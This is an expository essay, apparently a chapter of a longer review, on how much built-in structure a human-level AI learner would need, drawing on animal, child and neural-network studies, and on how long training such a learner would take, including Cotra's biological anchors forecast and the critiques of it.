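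However, playing a game doesn't change Astra's weights, so unless someone saves its notes, it starts the next game with no trace of the last one. Even within a game, memory seems to have been a major obstacle. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's scores tripled when it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long records. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

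Most of the games also take people only a few minutes to finish, whereas Patel guessed that a new employee at Sutskever's company needs about six months to become useful. In the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

A model with a permanent notebook it could search would remember a customer's preferences or the quirks of a company's software without any change to its weights. Such notes might be enough to make the learning last, and Javed accepts that text in the input can do part of the job. But he and Sutton argue that new abstractions have to form in the weights, as they did in pretraining. Similarly, reading a surgeon's notes on an operation won't give anyone her skill.

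Astra is therefore good evidence that a trained model can learn an unfamiliar task in a single session, which is all ARC-AGI-3 was designed to show. Testing for Sutskever's student would require teaching a model a job over several months, then checking whether it still did the job better than a fresh copy with the same manuals.

### A learner without a culture

One critic of Byrnes's essay objected that even if Byrnes is right and somebody finds the algorithm of the human cortex, it will do nothing interesting without a good environment and other people to imitate. Bright children can solve problems without going to school, but they have still learned a language and many habits from adults, and they live among books and tools that other people made. The critic knew of no brilliant person who had grown up without human company. If the critic is right, the poor performance of today's cortex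 simulations doesn't prove that the theories behind them are wrong, because nobody has run those simulations in a good environment with people to imitate.

Byrnes accepted part of this. He had written that a simulation based on a correct theory would do everything a human cortex does, and he changed the sentence to say that people could turn the theory into such a simulation. Somebody would still have to provide the environment, but he doesn't expect that to be hard. He guesses that a simulated world with blocks to stack, and free two-way access to the internet, especially YouTube, would probably be enough to make the machine capable, though not safe.

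He also disputed how much learners need to imitate. In Nicaragua, deaf children who had never been exposed to a grammatical language created a new sign language. This is strong evidence that children bring a lot to language that nobody taught them. But they created it as a group, and they didn't also have to invent arithmetic or medicine.

History supports the critic on competence and Byrnes on learning ability. As the speakers in the Sequoia Capital conversation agreed, people's knowledge has grown enormously while their brains have hardly changed. A farmer in the year 1000 had the same kind of brain as a rocket engineer. With the right schooling he could perhaps have become an engineer, but he could not have built a rocket at the time.

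A machine could get that accumulated knowledge much faster than people did, because most of it is already on the internet. The machine would still need enough built-in structure to make sense of the first video or page of text it encountered.

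## How much has to be built in: evidence from animals, children and neural networks

A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt from the start. Neither has had time to learn much, so most of these abilities must come from innate structure, meaning whatever is fixed before an individual has any experience. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) that innate wiring is the main reason children learn quickly. If he is right, the designer of a human-level learner has to supply a lot of structure. Many AI researchers think the reason is instead a powerful learning algorithm in the brain that nobody has discovered yet, in which case the designer needs little more than that algorithm and something for it to learn from.

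### What newborns can do

Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity. When a mother of one species fosters pups of another, the pups still dig like their biological parents. Zador uses two hypothetical competing species to explain why evolution favors innate skills. One performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If both reach the same adult level, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive that month and its generations are shorter. Learning has the advantage when it leads to better adult performance, for example in a changing environment. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

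Humans rely on learning more than perhaps any other animal. Gopnik describes childhood as a protected period for exploring many possible ideas, before adult life demands planning toward particular goals. But babies are born with some preferences. According to *Face detection mechanisms*, within minutes of birth they prefer to look at three dark patches arranged like two eyes above a mouth. Chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face also prefer face-like patterns. Lorenzi, Nadalin and colleagues (2024) add in *Noncortical coding of biological motion in newborn chicks' brain* that newborn babies and chicks prefer dots that move like a living animal.

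Experience then refines these preferences. *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques that spent their first months without seeing any faces. They still preferred faces, and it made no difference whether the faces were human or monkey. After seeing only one kind, they came to prefer it. A crude preference for faces contains little knowledge, but it can guide a lot of later learning, because a baby that looks at faces gets more practice with them.

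### Chicks and networks that saw the same things

Perceiving objects takes more than a preference. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that babies have innate systems for tracking and representing objects, part of what she calls core knowledge. As Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, explain, theories of this kind assume that a newborn's visual experience is too sparse and noisy to learn from without such help. They tested the assumption by giving neural networks the same visual surroundings as 35 chicks from an earlier experiment:

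1. The chicks hatched in darkness. Each spent its first week alone in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one on a screen, turning back and forth through 60 degrees.
2. In the second week, one wall showed this object and the opposite wall showed an unfamiliar one. The familiar object appeared from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new. Chicks imprint on what they see early in life and stay near it, so a chick that spent more time by the familiar object had recognised it.
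3. The researchers built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual camera around in it, and trained networks on 10,000 of the resulting images, without labels.
4. They froze each network's weights and trained a simple classifier to tell the two objects apart from the network's output. The classifier learned from labelled images covering 11 of the viewpoint ranges and then had to handle the twelfth.

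The chicks recognised their object from the new viewpoints, even when turning it changed the image more than swapping it for the other object did. Networks trained by five methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, where guessing would score 50%.

These networks used convolution, so they had some built-in structure suited to vision. The team measured how much this contributed by testing networks with random weights. An untrained network with 10 layers scored 60.1%, and one with 34 layers scored 76.1%. After training by the most successful method, the 10-layer network reached 88.9%, overtaking the 34-layer one, which gained only 4.2 points. On this task, then, learning could replace built-in structure.

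Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, had already tested transformers without convolution, which had to learn from the images even which parts of a picture were next to each other. Trained on 80,000 images, transformers of every size did at least as well as the chicks, though the smallest did worse than the rest. Convolutional networks trained in the same way scored about 7% higher. If a visual system learns from a new image every tenth of a second, a chick that is awake half the time gets about 430,000 images on its first day, more than five times as many as the transformers were given.

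The comparison has weaknesses. The networks' classifier received labelled examples of both objects, while the chicks had none. When the labels covered only one range of viewpoints, the networks did worse but still beat chance. The chicks also had an innate urge to stay near a familiar object, whereas the researchers had to give the networks a task. Recognising one object in an empty room is also only a small part of what Spelke's theory covers.

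Other experiments with chicks suggest that innate structure alone isn't enough. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects that had surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. Pandey, Lee and colleagues report that chicks form distorted representations of objects that move too quickly. A learning theory predicts results like these. Spelke could reply that an innate system needs suitable input before it starts working, but that would make her theory harder to distinguish from a learning theory.

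### What fits in a genome

Evolution passes on innate structure mainly through genes, so the size of the genome limits how much there can be. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes

For the brain, Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses. To list the wiring, the genome would have to name the neuron at the far end of every synapse. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits:

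10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460,000 gigabytes

The list would be about 600,000 times too big for the genome, a figure Zador rounds up to a million. *Lost in translation* uses a much lower estimate of one bit per synapse, but the brain would still need about 17,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. The roundworm's genome has ample room for its wiring. A table showing which of the worm's 302 neurons connect to which would take 302 × 302 bits, or about 91,000, and the genome holds about 200 million.

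A human genome therefore can't list the brain's connections, but it can specify rules for making them. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" fits on one line and produces a grid of any size. Other rules connect neurons with one chemical marker to neurons with another. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to the compressed middle layer of an image-generating network, where no single number corresponds to a nose or an ear. Similarly, genes jointly make some kinds of development more likely than others.

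The genome's size limits the length of the rules for building a brain, but not the brain's skill. The calculation therefore doesn't prove that nearly everything in the brain is learned, although people sometimes take it as proof. A compact rule can produce very specific behavior, as the burrowing mice show. And 0.75 gigabytes is enough to hold the text of more than a thousand books, but the genome also has to include the instructions for the rest of the body.

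Zador and Steve Byrnes draw opposite conclusions from the same calculation. Zador concludes that evolution has compressed a great deal of behavior into wiring rules, while Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the brain's learning method must be simple enough to fit in the genome. The calculation is compatible with both views, so the choice between them depends on what the wiring rules contain.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

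Zador and his colleagues later tested whether short rules could give a network real skill before any training. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, started with a network of 636,010 weights that recognises handwritten digits. They gave every neuron a binary label ten digits long, loosely modelled on chemical markers. A set of much smaller networks, the "genome", takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The team then repeated the following cycle 500 times:

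1. Train the large network briefly on the digits.
2. Train the genome to reproduce the large network's weights as well as it can.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the genome's version, and start again.

The aim is to make this quantity as small as possible:

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

G is the genome, E₀ is the large network's error before any training of its own, H is the genome's complexity, and γ sets how much complexity counts. In practice, the team chose a genome size and reduced the error as far as they could. A network with random weights scores about 10% on both tasks below.

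| Task | Compression | Score at switch-on, before training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

A short set of rules can therefore make a network competent on its first run. But on the photographs, the networks that started with a genome learned no faster than the others and only started further along the same learning curve. When a network with a genome made for digits had to sort pictures of clothing, it learned slightly more slowly, apparently because it first had to unlearn the digits.

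Some of the built-in structure did carry over to new tasks. When the team used the photograph genome for only the first layer of a network that then learned to read house numbers, the network reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when they copied the first layer's trained weights directly. Compression also improved the gait of a simulated cheetah. With ordinary training it often learned to tumble or slide along on its chin, while the version built from a genome ran normally and adapted faster when the team increased gravity by half. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that recurrent networks built with the same method handled harder tasks better than directly trained ones.

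The largest compression that Shuvaev and colleagues report is about 3,500-fold, for a video game, far below the brain's 600,000-fold. The genome also got its information from networks that had already trained on the task. Real genes can't copy what an animal learns in its lifetime, though the researchers argue that natural selection can have a similar effect over many generations. The experiment shows that a small genome can store a skill, but the skill still has to be found first.

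### Whether the cortex starts blank

Byrnes claims only that the cortex starts blank, not the whole brain. Evidence from newborns is consistent with this. When Lorenzi and colleagues showed animal-like motion to newly hatched chicks, the brain activity they found was outside the areas that correspond to the cortex, including in the hypothalamus. Babies' preference for faces may likewise depend on older structures beneath the cortex, which could direct a baby's attention while the cortex learned from whatever the baby looked at.

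Zador partly agrees. He notes that the visual and auditory areas of the cortex have similar wiring, and that the cortex may consist of many copies of one basic circuit. But he thinks the innate wiring also includes scaffolding for particular abilities, such as the area that most people use to recognise faces and the areas that process language. In the hippocampus, which lies outside the six-layered cortex, a map of space appears when young rats first explore outside the nest. Rats are born with the tendency to make these maps but have to learn what each one contains.

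Language is hard to explain if learners only absorb patterns from their surroundings. The deaf children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language, from the late 1970s on, had only gestures from home to build on. Younger children who arrived later learned the signs from older pupils and made them more systematic, so the grammar can't have come from imitation.

I think this case is strong evidence against a blank learner but only weak evidence against Byrnes's view. The children may have had innate structure specific to grammar. Or they may have had a strong urge to communicate and a general learning method that prefers regular patterns, which would have made the signs more regular as each group passed them on. We can't tell from this case which explanation is right. It does show that human learners can produce structure that was missing from their input, which pretraining on existing text doesn't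 require a model to do.

### How blank was AlphaZero?

The argument over innateness in AI became sharper with AlphaZero, a program DeepMind described in full in 2018. It started with random weights and no human games, and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. After nine hours of chess training, it was stronger than Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs.

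Gary Marcus replied that a system like this doesn't start from nothing. DeepMind's programmers had given it the rules, a method for searching through possible moves, and convolution, which suits a board of squares. He was right about all three, but the rules mattered less than they seemed to. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, learned to predict the results of its moves and matched AlphaZero at these games, though it still had the built-in search method.

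AlphaZero also needed far more practice than a person. It played about 44 million games of chess against itself, while somebody who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. AlphaZero's modest built-in structure was enough for it to reach superhuman skill, but not to learn from as few games as a person does.

Adam Gaier and David Ha went to the other extreme in 2019 with weight-agnostic networks, in which every connection has the same weight, so only the wiring can carry information. A search program tested many wiring diagrams, each with several values of the shared weight, and kept and modified the diagrams that did well. One network recognised handwritten digits with about 92% accuracy once the researchers picked a good value for the weight. Others could make a simulated robot walk.

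Such a network is competent before anyone trains its weights. But the search program had repeatedly tested its ancestors on the same task, so what was learned is stored in the wiring instead of the weights. The search also counts as training under the broad definition. Still, the result shows that structure alone can encode a skill, at least a narrow one.

### A child's worth of words

Children learn to talk from far less language than any leading model uses. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an opinion piece by a parent of two young children, calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would hear about 105 million words in four years. This is an upper limit, and the true figure is probably ten to a hundred times lower. The main pretraining run for Olmo 3 used 5.5 trillion tokens, more than 50,000 times the upper limit, if we ignore the small difference between words and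 tokens.

A child also sees and touches things and talks to people, so a word heard in conversation may teach more than a word in a model's training text. Researchers started the BabyLM Challenge in 2023 to find out how much models can learn from small amounts of text. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), it has two main tracks, one with fewer than 10 million words of training text and one with fewer than 100 million. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), Gul, Cotterell and colleagues announced a new track for the fourth round, with training text in English, Dutch and Chinese.

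In the 2024 round, the winning design combined predicting the next token with filling in missing ones. The organisers found that entries that used more computation generally scored higher, even though all entries had the same word limit. Some of the gap between children and models may therefore come from how much a learner learns from each sentence. In a separate track for text and images, no entry beat the organisers' baseline models, so adding pictures alone has not closed the gap.

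The contest only partly reproduces the conditions in which children learn language. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the text in the first round was the kind of language a child might encounter, and the rest included Wikipedia. Entrants could also train their models on the same text many times. In one of the main tests, a model has to choose between a correct sentence and a nearly identical incorrect one, which is a small part of what a four-year-old can do with language.

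*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that with so little text, the model's built-in biases mostly determine the result. These include its architecture, training procedure and initial weights. This is a drawback when using the models as a theory of human language, but it helps in studying innate structure, because a small data limit makes good and bad biases easier to tell apart.

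McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to supply a good bias before the network saw any English. They started with a Bayesian model, which gives every possible grammar a probability in advance, called a prior, and then updates it as examples arrive. Such models learn from few examples but are usually too restrictive to handle ordinary text. The researchers transferred the model's biases to a network by a method called meta-learning:

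θ ← θ − β · ∂/∂θ L₂(θ − α · ∂L₁/∂θ)

Here θ is the network's starting weights, and α and β are step sizes. The network takes a short step of training on some sentences from an artificial language, where its loss is L₁. The expression in brackets gives its weights after that step, and L₂ is its loss on other sentences from the same language. The rule changes the starting weights so that the short step would have given a lower L₂. Repeating this over many artificial languages produced a network that learned new ones from a few examples. It also learned some aspects of English syntax from ordinary text, and did better than a standard network on recursion, where one phrase contains another of the same kind.

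Tarshish and colleagues (2026) dispute that this network has a prior at all. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, they point out that the method only chooses favorable starting weights. A Bayesian learner's prior counts against complicated grammars throughout learning, but starting weights don't constrain the network in this way because further training can move it anywhere. They report that the network fits its examples too closely and does poorly on unseen data, unlike a genuine Bayesian learner.

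If they are right, a designer who wants a human-like learner may have to change both the network's starting weights and what it is rewarded for throughout its life. The genome experiment also suggests this, since better starting weights gave that network a head start but not a better way of learning.

### Whether evolution was the training

Supporters of training can answer all the evidence from animals by saying that innate structure also comes from training, which evolution carried out. Zador largely agrees. He describes an outer loop, in which evolution shapes the genome over generations, and an inner loop, in which each animal learns during its life. He suggests that what engineers call supervised learning might just as accurately be called "supervised evolution", because training a network from random weights has to accomplish what both loops do in animals.

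The comparison is useful, but the size of the genome limits it. The human genome fits into 0.75 gigabytes, while the weights of the larger Olmo 3 model take up 64 gigabytes. Evolution therefore can't have given people, through their genes, anything like the store of facts that pretraining gives a model. Genes don't even contain a particular language, since a child of any ancestry can grow up speaking any language. Evolution could instead pass on a body, some drives and preferences, and a way of learning.

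Ilya Sutskever made a related argument in his interview with Patel. He thought evolution might explain why people see and move so well, because our ancestors needed those abilities for hundreds of millions of years, but that it probably doesn't explain skill at mathematics or programming, which are too recent. Since people learn those well too, he concluded that they have a better general method of learning, not just better innate knowledge. The argument is suggestive, although old abilities such as planning a route or keeping track of objects may help with new subjects.

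He also thought evolution had built in a sense of how well things are going. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose a pair of socks and made terrible financial decisions. If emotions guide decisions like this, they are a good example of innate structure that is simple, useful in almost any situation and easy to overlook when designing a machine.

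Even if evolution counts as training, developers may not have to repeat it. Evolution had to find the structure by trial and error over countless lives. An engineer who worked out that structure could program it directly, as programmers did with convolution, which was partly inspired by the visual system. Knowing that human abilities came from evolution therefore doesn't settle how much work it would take to reproduce them.

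### An experiment that could decide it

The chick studies suggest an experiment to settle how much has to be built in. Researchers would record what children see and hear from birth, then train many networks on the same recordings. The networks would differ only in their built-in structure. The simplest would have a general learning rule and random weights, others would also have innate preferences for faces and voices, and the most elaborate would have systems for tracking objects or a bias toward certain kinds of grammar. Researchers would then give all the networks the tests that psychologists give to toddlers.

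If the simplest networks did as well as three-year-olds, innate knowledge of objects and grammar would be unnecessary, and Byrnes would be largely right. If networks succeeded only after designers added particular systems, Spelke and Zador would have the better case, and engineers would know what to build in. Pandey, Lee and colleagues report that networks trained on video from cameras worn by children develop some visual skills resembling those of people. But a network trained on recordings can't decide where to look or what to pick up, as a child does, so a fair test would also let the networks control a body in a simulated home.

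The designers would have to fix the built-in structure before seeing the tests. Otherwise they could keep adjusting it until the networks passed, which would be another round of training. If every network failed, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was missing innate structure or a learning rule much worse than the brain's.

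## How long training would take and what that implies for the date

A human-level AI would still have to learn most of what an adult knows, whatever structure its designers build in, and people take decades to do that. A machine might need far less time, because a computer can run a learning algorithm faster than a brain does and spread the work over thousands of chips.

### A lifetime of computation

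In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander explains a common estimate of how much computation growing up takes. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal does roughly the work of one FLOP. (Zador's count was 10¹⁴ synapses, but the other numbers are no more exact.) Growing up takes about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

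The figure for the brain comes from a report by Joe Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. His range was 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so a lifetime could take 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for brain emulation were higher, starting at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, because an emulation has to imitate the cells as well as do their work.

Olmo 3 makes a good comparison. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP for each weight and each token, so the main pretraining run of the larger model took:

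6 × (32 × 10⁹ weights) × (5.5 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training Olmo 3 took about 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly one human lifetime of brain computation, and cost only around $2 million. Olmo 3 did not gain an adult's abilities, so that much computation is not enough with its training method. But with a method as efficient as the brain's, the computation would be cheap.

Training would also be quick. The chips that trained Olmo 3 averaged about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, so a cluster of 33,000 of them would sustain about 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. Leading developers already have clusters of this size.

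### What limits the speed

More chips help only if they can work at the same time. Some steps have to wait for others. Each change to a network's weights starts from the result of the last one, and a child has to learn to count before learning to multiply. The useful measure is therefore how much faster than a person the machine can get through its experience. Thirty years of experience takes thirty years at normal speed, 110 days at 100 times normal speed and 11 days at 1,000 times.

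In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Steve Byrnes roughly estimates how fast training could be. AlphaStar, DeepMind's *StarCraft* program, trained for 14 days and used about 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would take 140 days, about 80 times faster than a person grows up. This works only if the new algorithm splits across chips as well as AlphaStar's did. Byrnes thinks it would, because the brain's parts are too slow for it to rely on a long chain of fast steps. Chips are around 10 million times faster than neurons, so even if engineers were 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up the work, they could still run the algorithm at 100 times human speed.

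Chips also have to exchange results, and the evidence on how fast they can do this looked less encouraging. The research group AI Impacts compared brains with supercomputers by how many signals each can send per second between points in its network. It estimated 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ for the brain, which the best supercomputers of 2015 could not quite match. If communication speed were the true limit, training could take decades.

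Byrnes replies that the supercomputer test sends signals between random points, so almost every signal has to travel from one chip to another, whereas most of the brain's connections are short. If 400 chips, about as many as AlphaStar used, each simulated a cube of brain 13.5 millimetres wide, most signals would stay on their chip. Only signals that travelled on long-range fibres or crossed the border between two cubes would leave it. Byrnes estimates that these would come to about a thousandth of the AI Impacts figure. A second way of counting fibres gave him a number 17 times higher, but the traffic would still be about a hundred times lower than AI Impacts assumed. He warns that he is no expert on parallel computing. His calculation is also for a simulated brain, and another learning algorithm could need more or less communication.

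Experience with people is harder to speed up, because a person can't hold a conversation a thousand times faster than usual. Suppose a share f of the 30 years has to happen at normal speed, and the machine goes through the rest s times faster. The total time is:

T = 30 years × [f + (1 − f)/s]

With s = 1,000, training takes 11 days if none of it has to happen at normal speed, four months if 1% does, and three years if 10% does. Faster chips would hardly shorten the last two, so a forecaster who expects a machine to need a human-style upbringing should focus much more on f, the share that must happen at normal speed, than on computing power.

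Byrnes discusses an extreme case in which a machine can learn only by controlling a robot, handling objects and chatting with people for tens of thousands of hours. Twenty thousand hours of training would take more than two years without a break. He considers this case very unlikely and expects developers to use videos, books and virtual worlds, with a little real-world practice at the end. People who have lived only in the real world quickly learn to move around in virtual reality, and he expects machines trained in virtual worlds to adapt quickly to the real one.

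Many copies could also share the work of gathering experience, if developers found a good way to combine what the copies learned. Pretraining avoids the delay because the text already exists, but a machine like Sutskever's student would still need to spend time in the workplace. The first such machine could learn only from people, but later ones could learn faster from other machines.

### How long developers would let a run go on

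When technology is improving quickly, a long training run is wasteful. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and has to choose the chips, methods and budget at the start of the run. A longer run has more time but starts with worse technology. Suppose too that effective computation, meaning raw computation multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms, grows by a factor of g each year. A run of T years that ends on the chosen date then gets an amount proportional to:

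T × g^(−T)

This is highest when T = 1/ln g. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander gives the recent growth of effective computation as 10.7 times a year, which makes the best length about five months. A year-long run would get only 60% as much. If growth slowed to a factor of 3 a year, the best length would be about eleven months. The formula is too strict in one way, because developers can add chips or improve the method partway through. But while progress lasts, nobody has a reason to start a ten-year training run, since a rival could start nine years later and finish first with a better model.

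Actual runs have been short. AlphaStar's took two weeks, GPT-3's took a few months, and pretraining for leading models still takes weeks or months.

A project may need more than one training run. Turing's plan of teaching one child machine after another would take centuries if each one needed a human childhood. Byrnes expects one or two full-length runs to be enough, after many smaller experiments. He believes OpenAI trained GPT-3 at full size only once, with settings it had worked out from smaller models. He adds that if a run goes wrong, developers may be able to repair the partly trained model and continue.

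By 2025 Byrnes was more confident about speed. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that a brain-like learner could go from random weights to adult level in "maybe a couple weeks". He assumes that it would learn more than 100 times faster than a person, partly because chips are fast and can share the work, and partly because human childhood is an inefficient way to learn. He had pointed out in 2021 that some 15-year-olds program better than most adults, even though they didn't spend every minute of those years studying. He also argues that nobody would put up with a year-long run when a few months of engineering could make it much faster.

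His numbers are a little optimistic even on his own assumptions. At 100 times human speed, 30 years of experience takes 110 days, and fitting it into two weeks requires almost 800 times human speed. The computation is less of a problem. He expects training to need about a thousandth of what language models used in 2022, when GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which ten chips running at Olmo 3's rate would complete in 77 days. With 55 chips, which almost any university could afford, it would take two weeks.

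A critic who replied to the essay expects the first versions of a new algorithm to be much less efficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime, or 10²⁷ FLOP, to match top experts. That would take the cluster described earlier more than three years, and a cluster ten times as large about four months. So even on the critic's assumptions, a large company, but not a small team, could do the training.

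Byrnes expects the engineering to take longer than the training. Deep learning took about seven years to get from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the boom in 2012, to GPT-2 in 2019. Engineers spent that time writing software tools, designing chips and training a workforce. A new algorithm could reuse much of this, so in 2021 he guessed that the engineering would take three to six years. He thought there was at least a 25% chance that people would go from understanding the algorithm to using it on an industrial scale in less than ten years, but he could not say when anyone would understand it.

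### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to estimate a date from computation. Her 2020 draft report estimated when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Alexander thinks such a system would probably have to be about as smart as a person. Since nobody knew how much computation the training would take, Cotra made several guesses based on biology, called anchors, and gave each a weight.

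Three of the anchors assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain. Cotra supposed that people would design it somewhat less efficiently than evolution designed the brain, so it would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run and would have about 10¹⁵ weights. From past results on how much data networks of different sizes need, she estimated that training it would take:

H × 10³⁰ FLOP

H is the horizon, roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. The horizon is about a second for playing a slot machine and may be years for founding a company. The right value depends on whether a machine can learn long tasks in pieces. A short horizon may be enough if writing a good book is mostly a matter of writing good sentences, but the horizon is long if a writer can learn only by finishing whole books and finding out whether they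 are good. Cotra considered this the largest uncertainty in the report.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published a guide to the report in 2022, which gives these values:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as one brain performs by age 32, after adjustments | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
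| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 1,000 to a million seconds (12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, H from a million to a billion seconds (32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | As many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low. Alexander's summary gives the short horizon 20% and the long one 15%, while Epoch's gives them 15% and 20%. He also gives lower figures for the neural networks (10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶), apparently because he used the bottom of each range of H.

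The lifetime anchor is much higher than the 10²⁴ FLOP calculated above. Cotra multiplied that figure by about 1,000 because machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. She then ruled out the lowest values, reasoning that companies could already afford that much computation and would have built transformative AI if it were enough. The resulting 10²⁸ FLOP would take 32 years on the 10¹⁹ FLOP/s cluster, the same length as the childhood used in the estimate.

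The evolution anchor is even rougher. Animals have had neurons for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Alexander's version of the calculation multiplies this by 10²⁰ animals alive at any one time and 10⁵ FLOP per second for each, as if every animal were a nematode worm. Cotra treats the genome anchor as a search like evolution's, in which testing one change takes years, so the anchor's figure is high even though the genome is small.

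To estimate a date from the computation needed for training, Cotra predicted that better algorithms would halve that computation every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half. She expected developers to spend $1 billion on one training run in 2025 and to double that amount every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

Alexander's medium-horizon figure for training is 10³³ FLOP. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the run would have cost $10 quadrillion, more money than there was in the world. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every two and a half years, and the price of computation falls at the same rate, both will have halved eight times by 2040. That would cut the cost by a factor of 256 × 256, to about $150 billion. Developers would by then be willing to spend about $180 billion, so the model could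 appear that year.

Combining all the anchors, Cotra got a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. By 2022 she had moved her own estimate to around 2040.

In 2022, Alexander tested several changes to the assumptions. He raised the weights on the lifetime and evolution anchors, cut developers' spending to a tenth, and made prices fall more slowly but algorithms improve faster. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He also noticed that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, although their estimates of the computation needed differed enormously. This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because it comes partly from using the same growth rates for every anchor. When affordable computation grows by a constant factor every year, even a thousandfold error in an anchor moves its date by only about eight years at the rates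 Cotra assumed before spending reaches its limit.

### Unknown keys and missing algorithms

Yudkowsky thought the whole method was mistaken. In a 2021 debate about the future of AI, he told Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, that Cotra was matching "an unknown key to an unknown lock", because nobody knew how the first AGI would use computation or how the brain used it. He compared this with energy. People know in detail how human bodies and computers use energy, so nobody would estimate the energy use of one from that of the other. He expected that anyone who learned how general intelligence works would find the comparison of computation equally unhelpful.

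Alexander illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict space travel. The scientist observes that the moon travels through space, measures its size, and works out when ships will be that big.

Ngo doubted that knowing more would always move people toward Yudkowsky's views. The fast rise of humans had once convinced him that AI would also improve very suddenly. But the more he learned about that rise, the more he attributed it to culture, which would not play the same part in training AI. His example weakens Yudkowsky's general claim about what people learn from details, but it doesn't show that any of Cotra's anchors is right.

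A better reply is that a forecaster needs some estimate, and a weighted average of several guesses may do better than any one of them. Alexander found that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so removing them and keeping a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. But averaging only reduces errors that point in different directions. If all the anchors share a false assumption, such as that developers will keep using something like the networks of 2020, the average will depend on it too.

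Cotra put little weight on the lifetime anchor because companies could already have paid for that much computation. Byrnes disputed this reasoning in a 2021 essay. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence depends on an undiscovered learning algorithm unlike a neural network's. He argued that a company can't run an algorithm nobody has discovered, however much money it has, so the fact that nobody built AGI in 2019 is no evidence about how much computation it needs.

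He also rejected the extra factor of 1,000. The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is an estimate of what a digital computer would need to do the brain's work, so it already allows for computers being less efficient than brains. Once engineers understood the algorithm, they might need far less. His example is a circuit of 30 neurons that sends a wave of activity around in a loop. A computer could simulate every neuron, or a programmer could write one line that calculates a sine wave, which uses far less computation and may do the same job.

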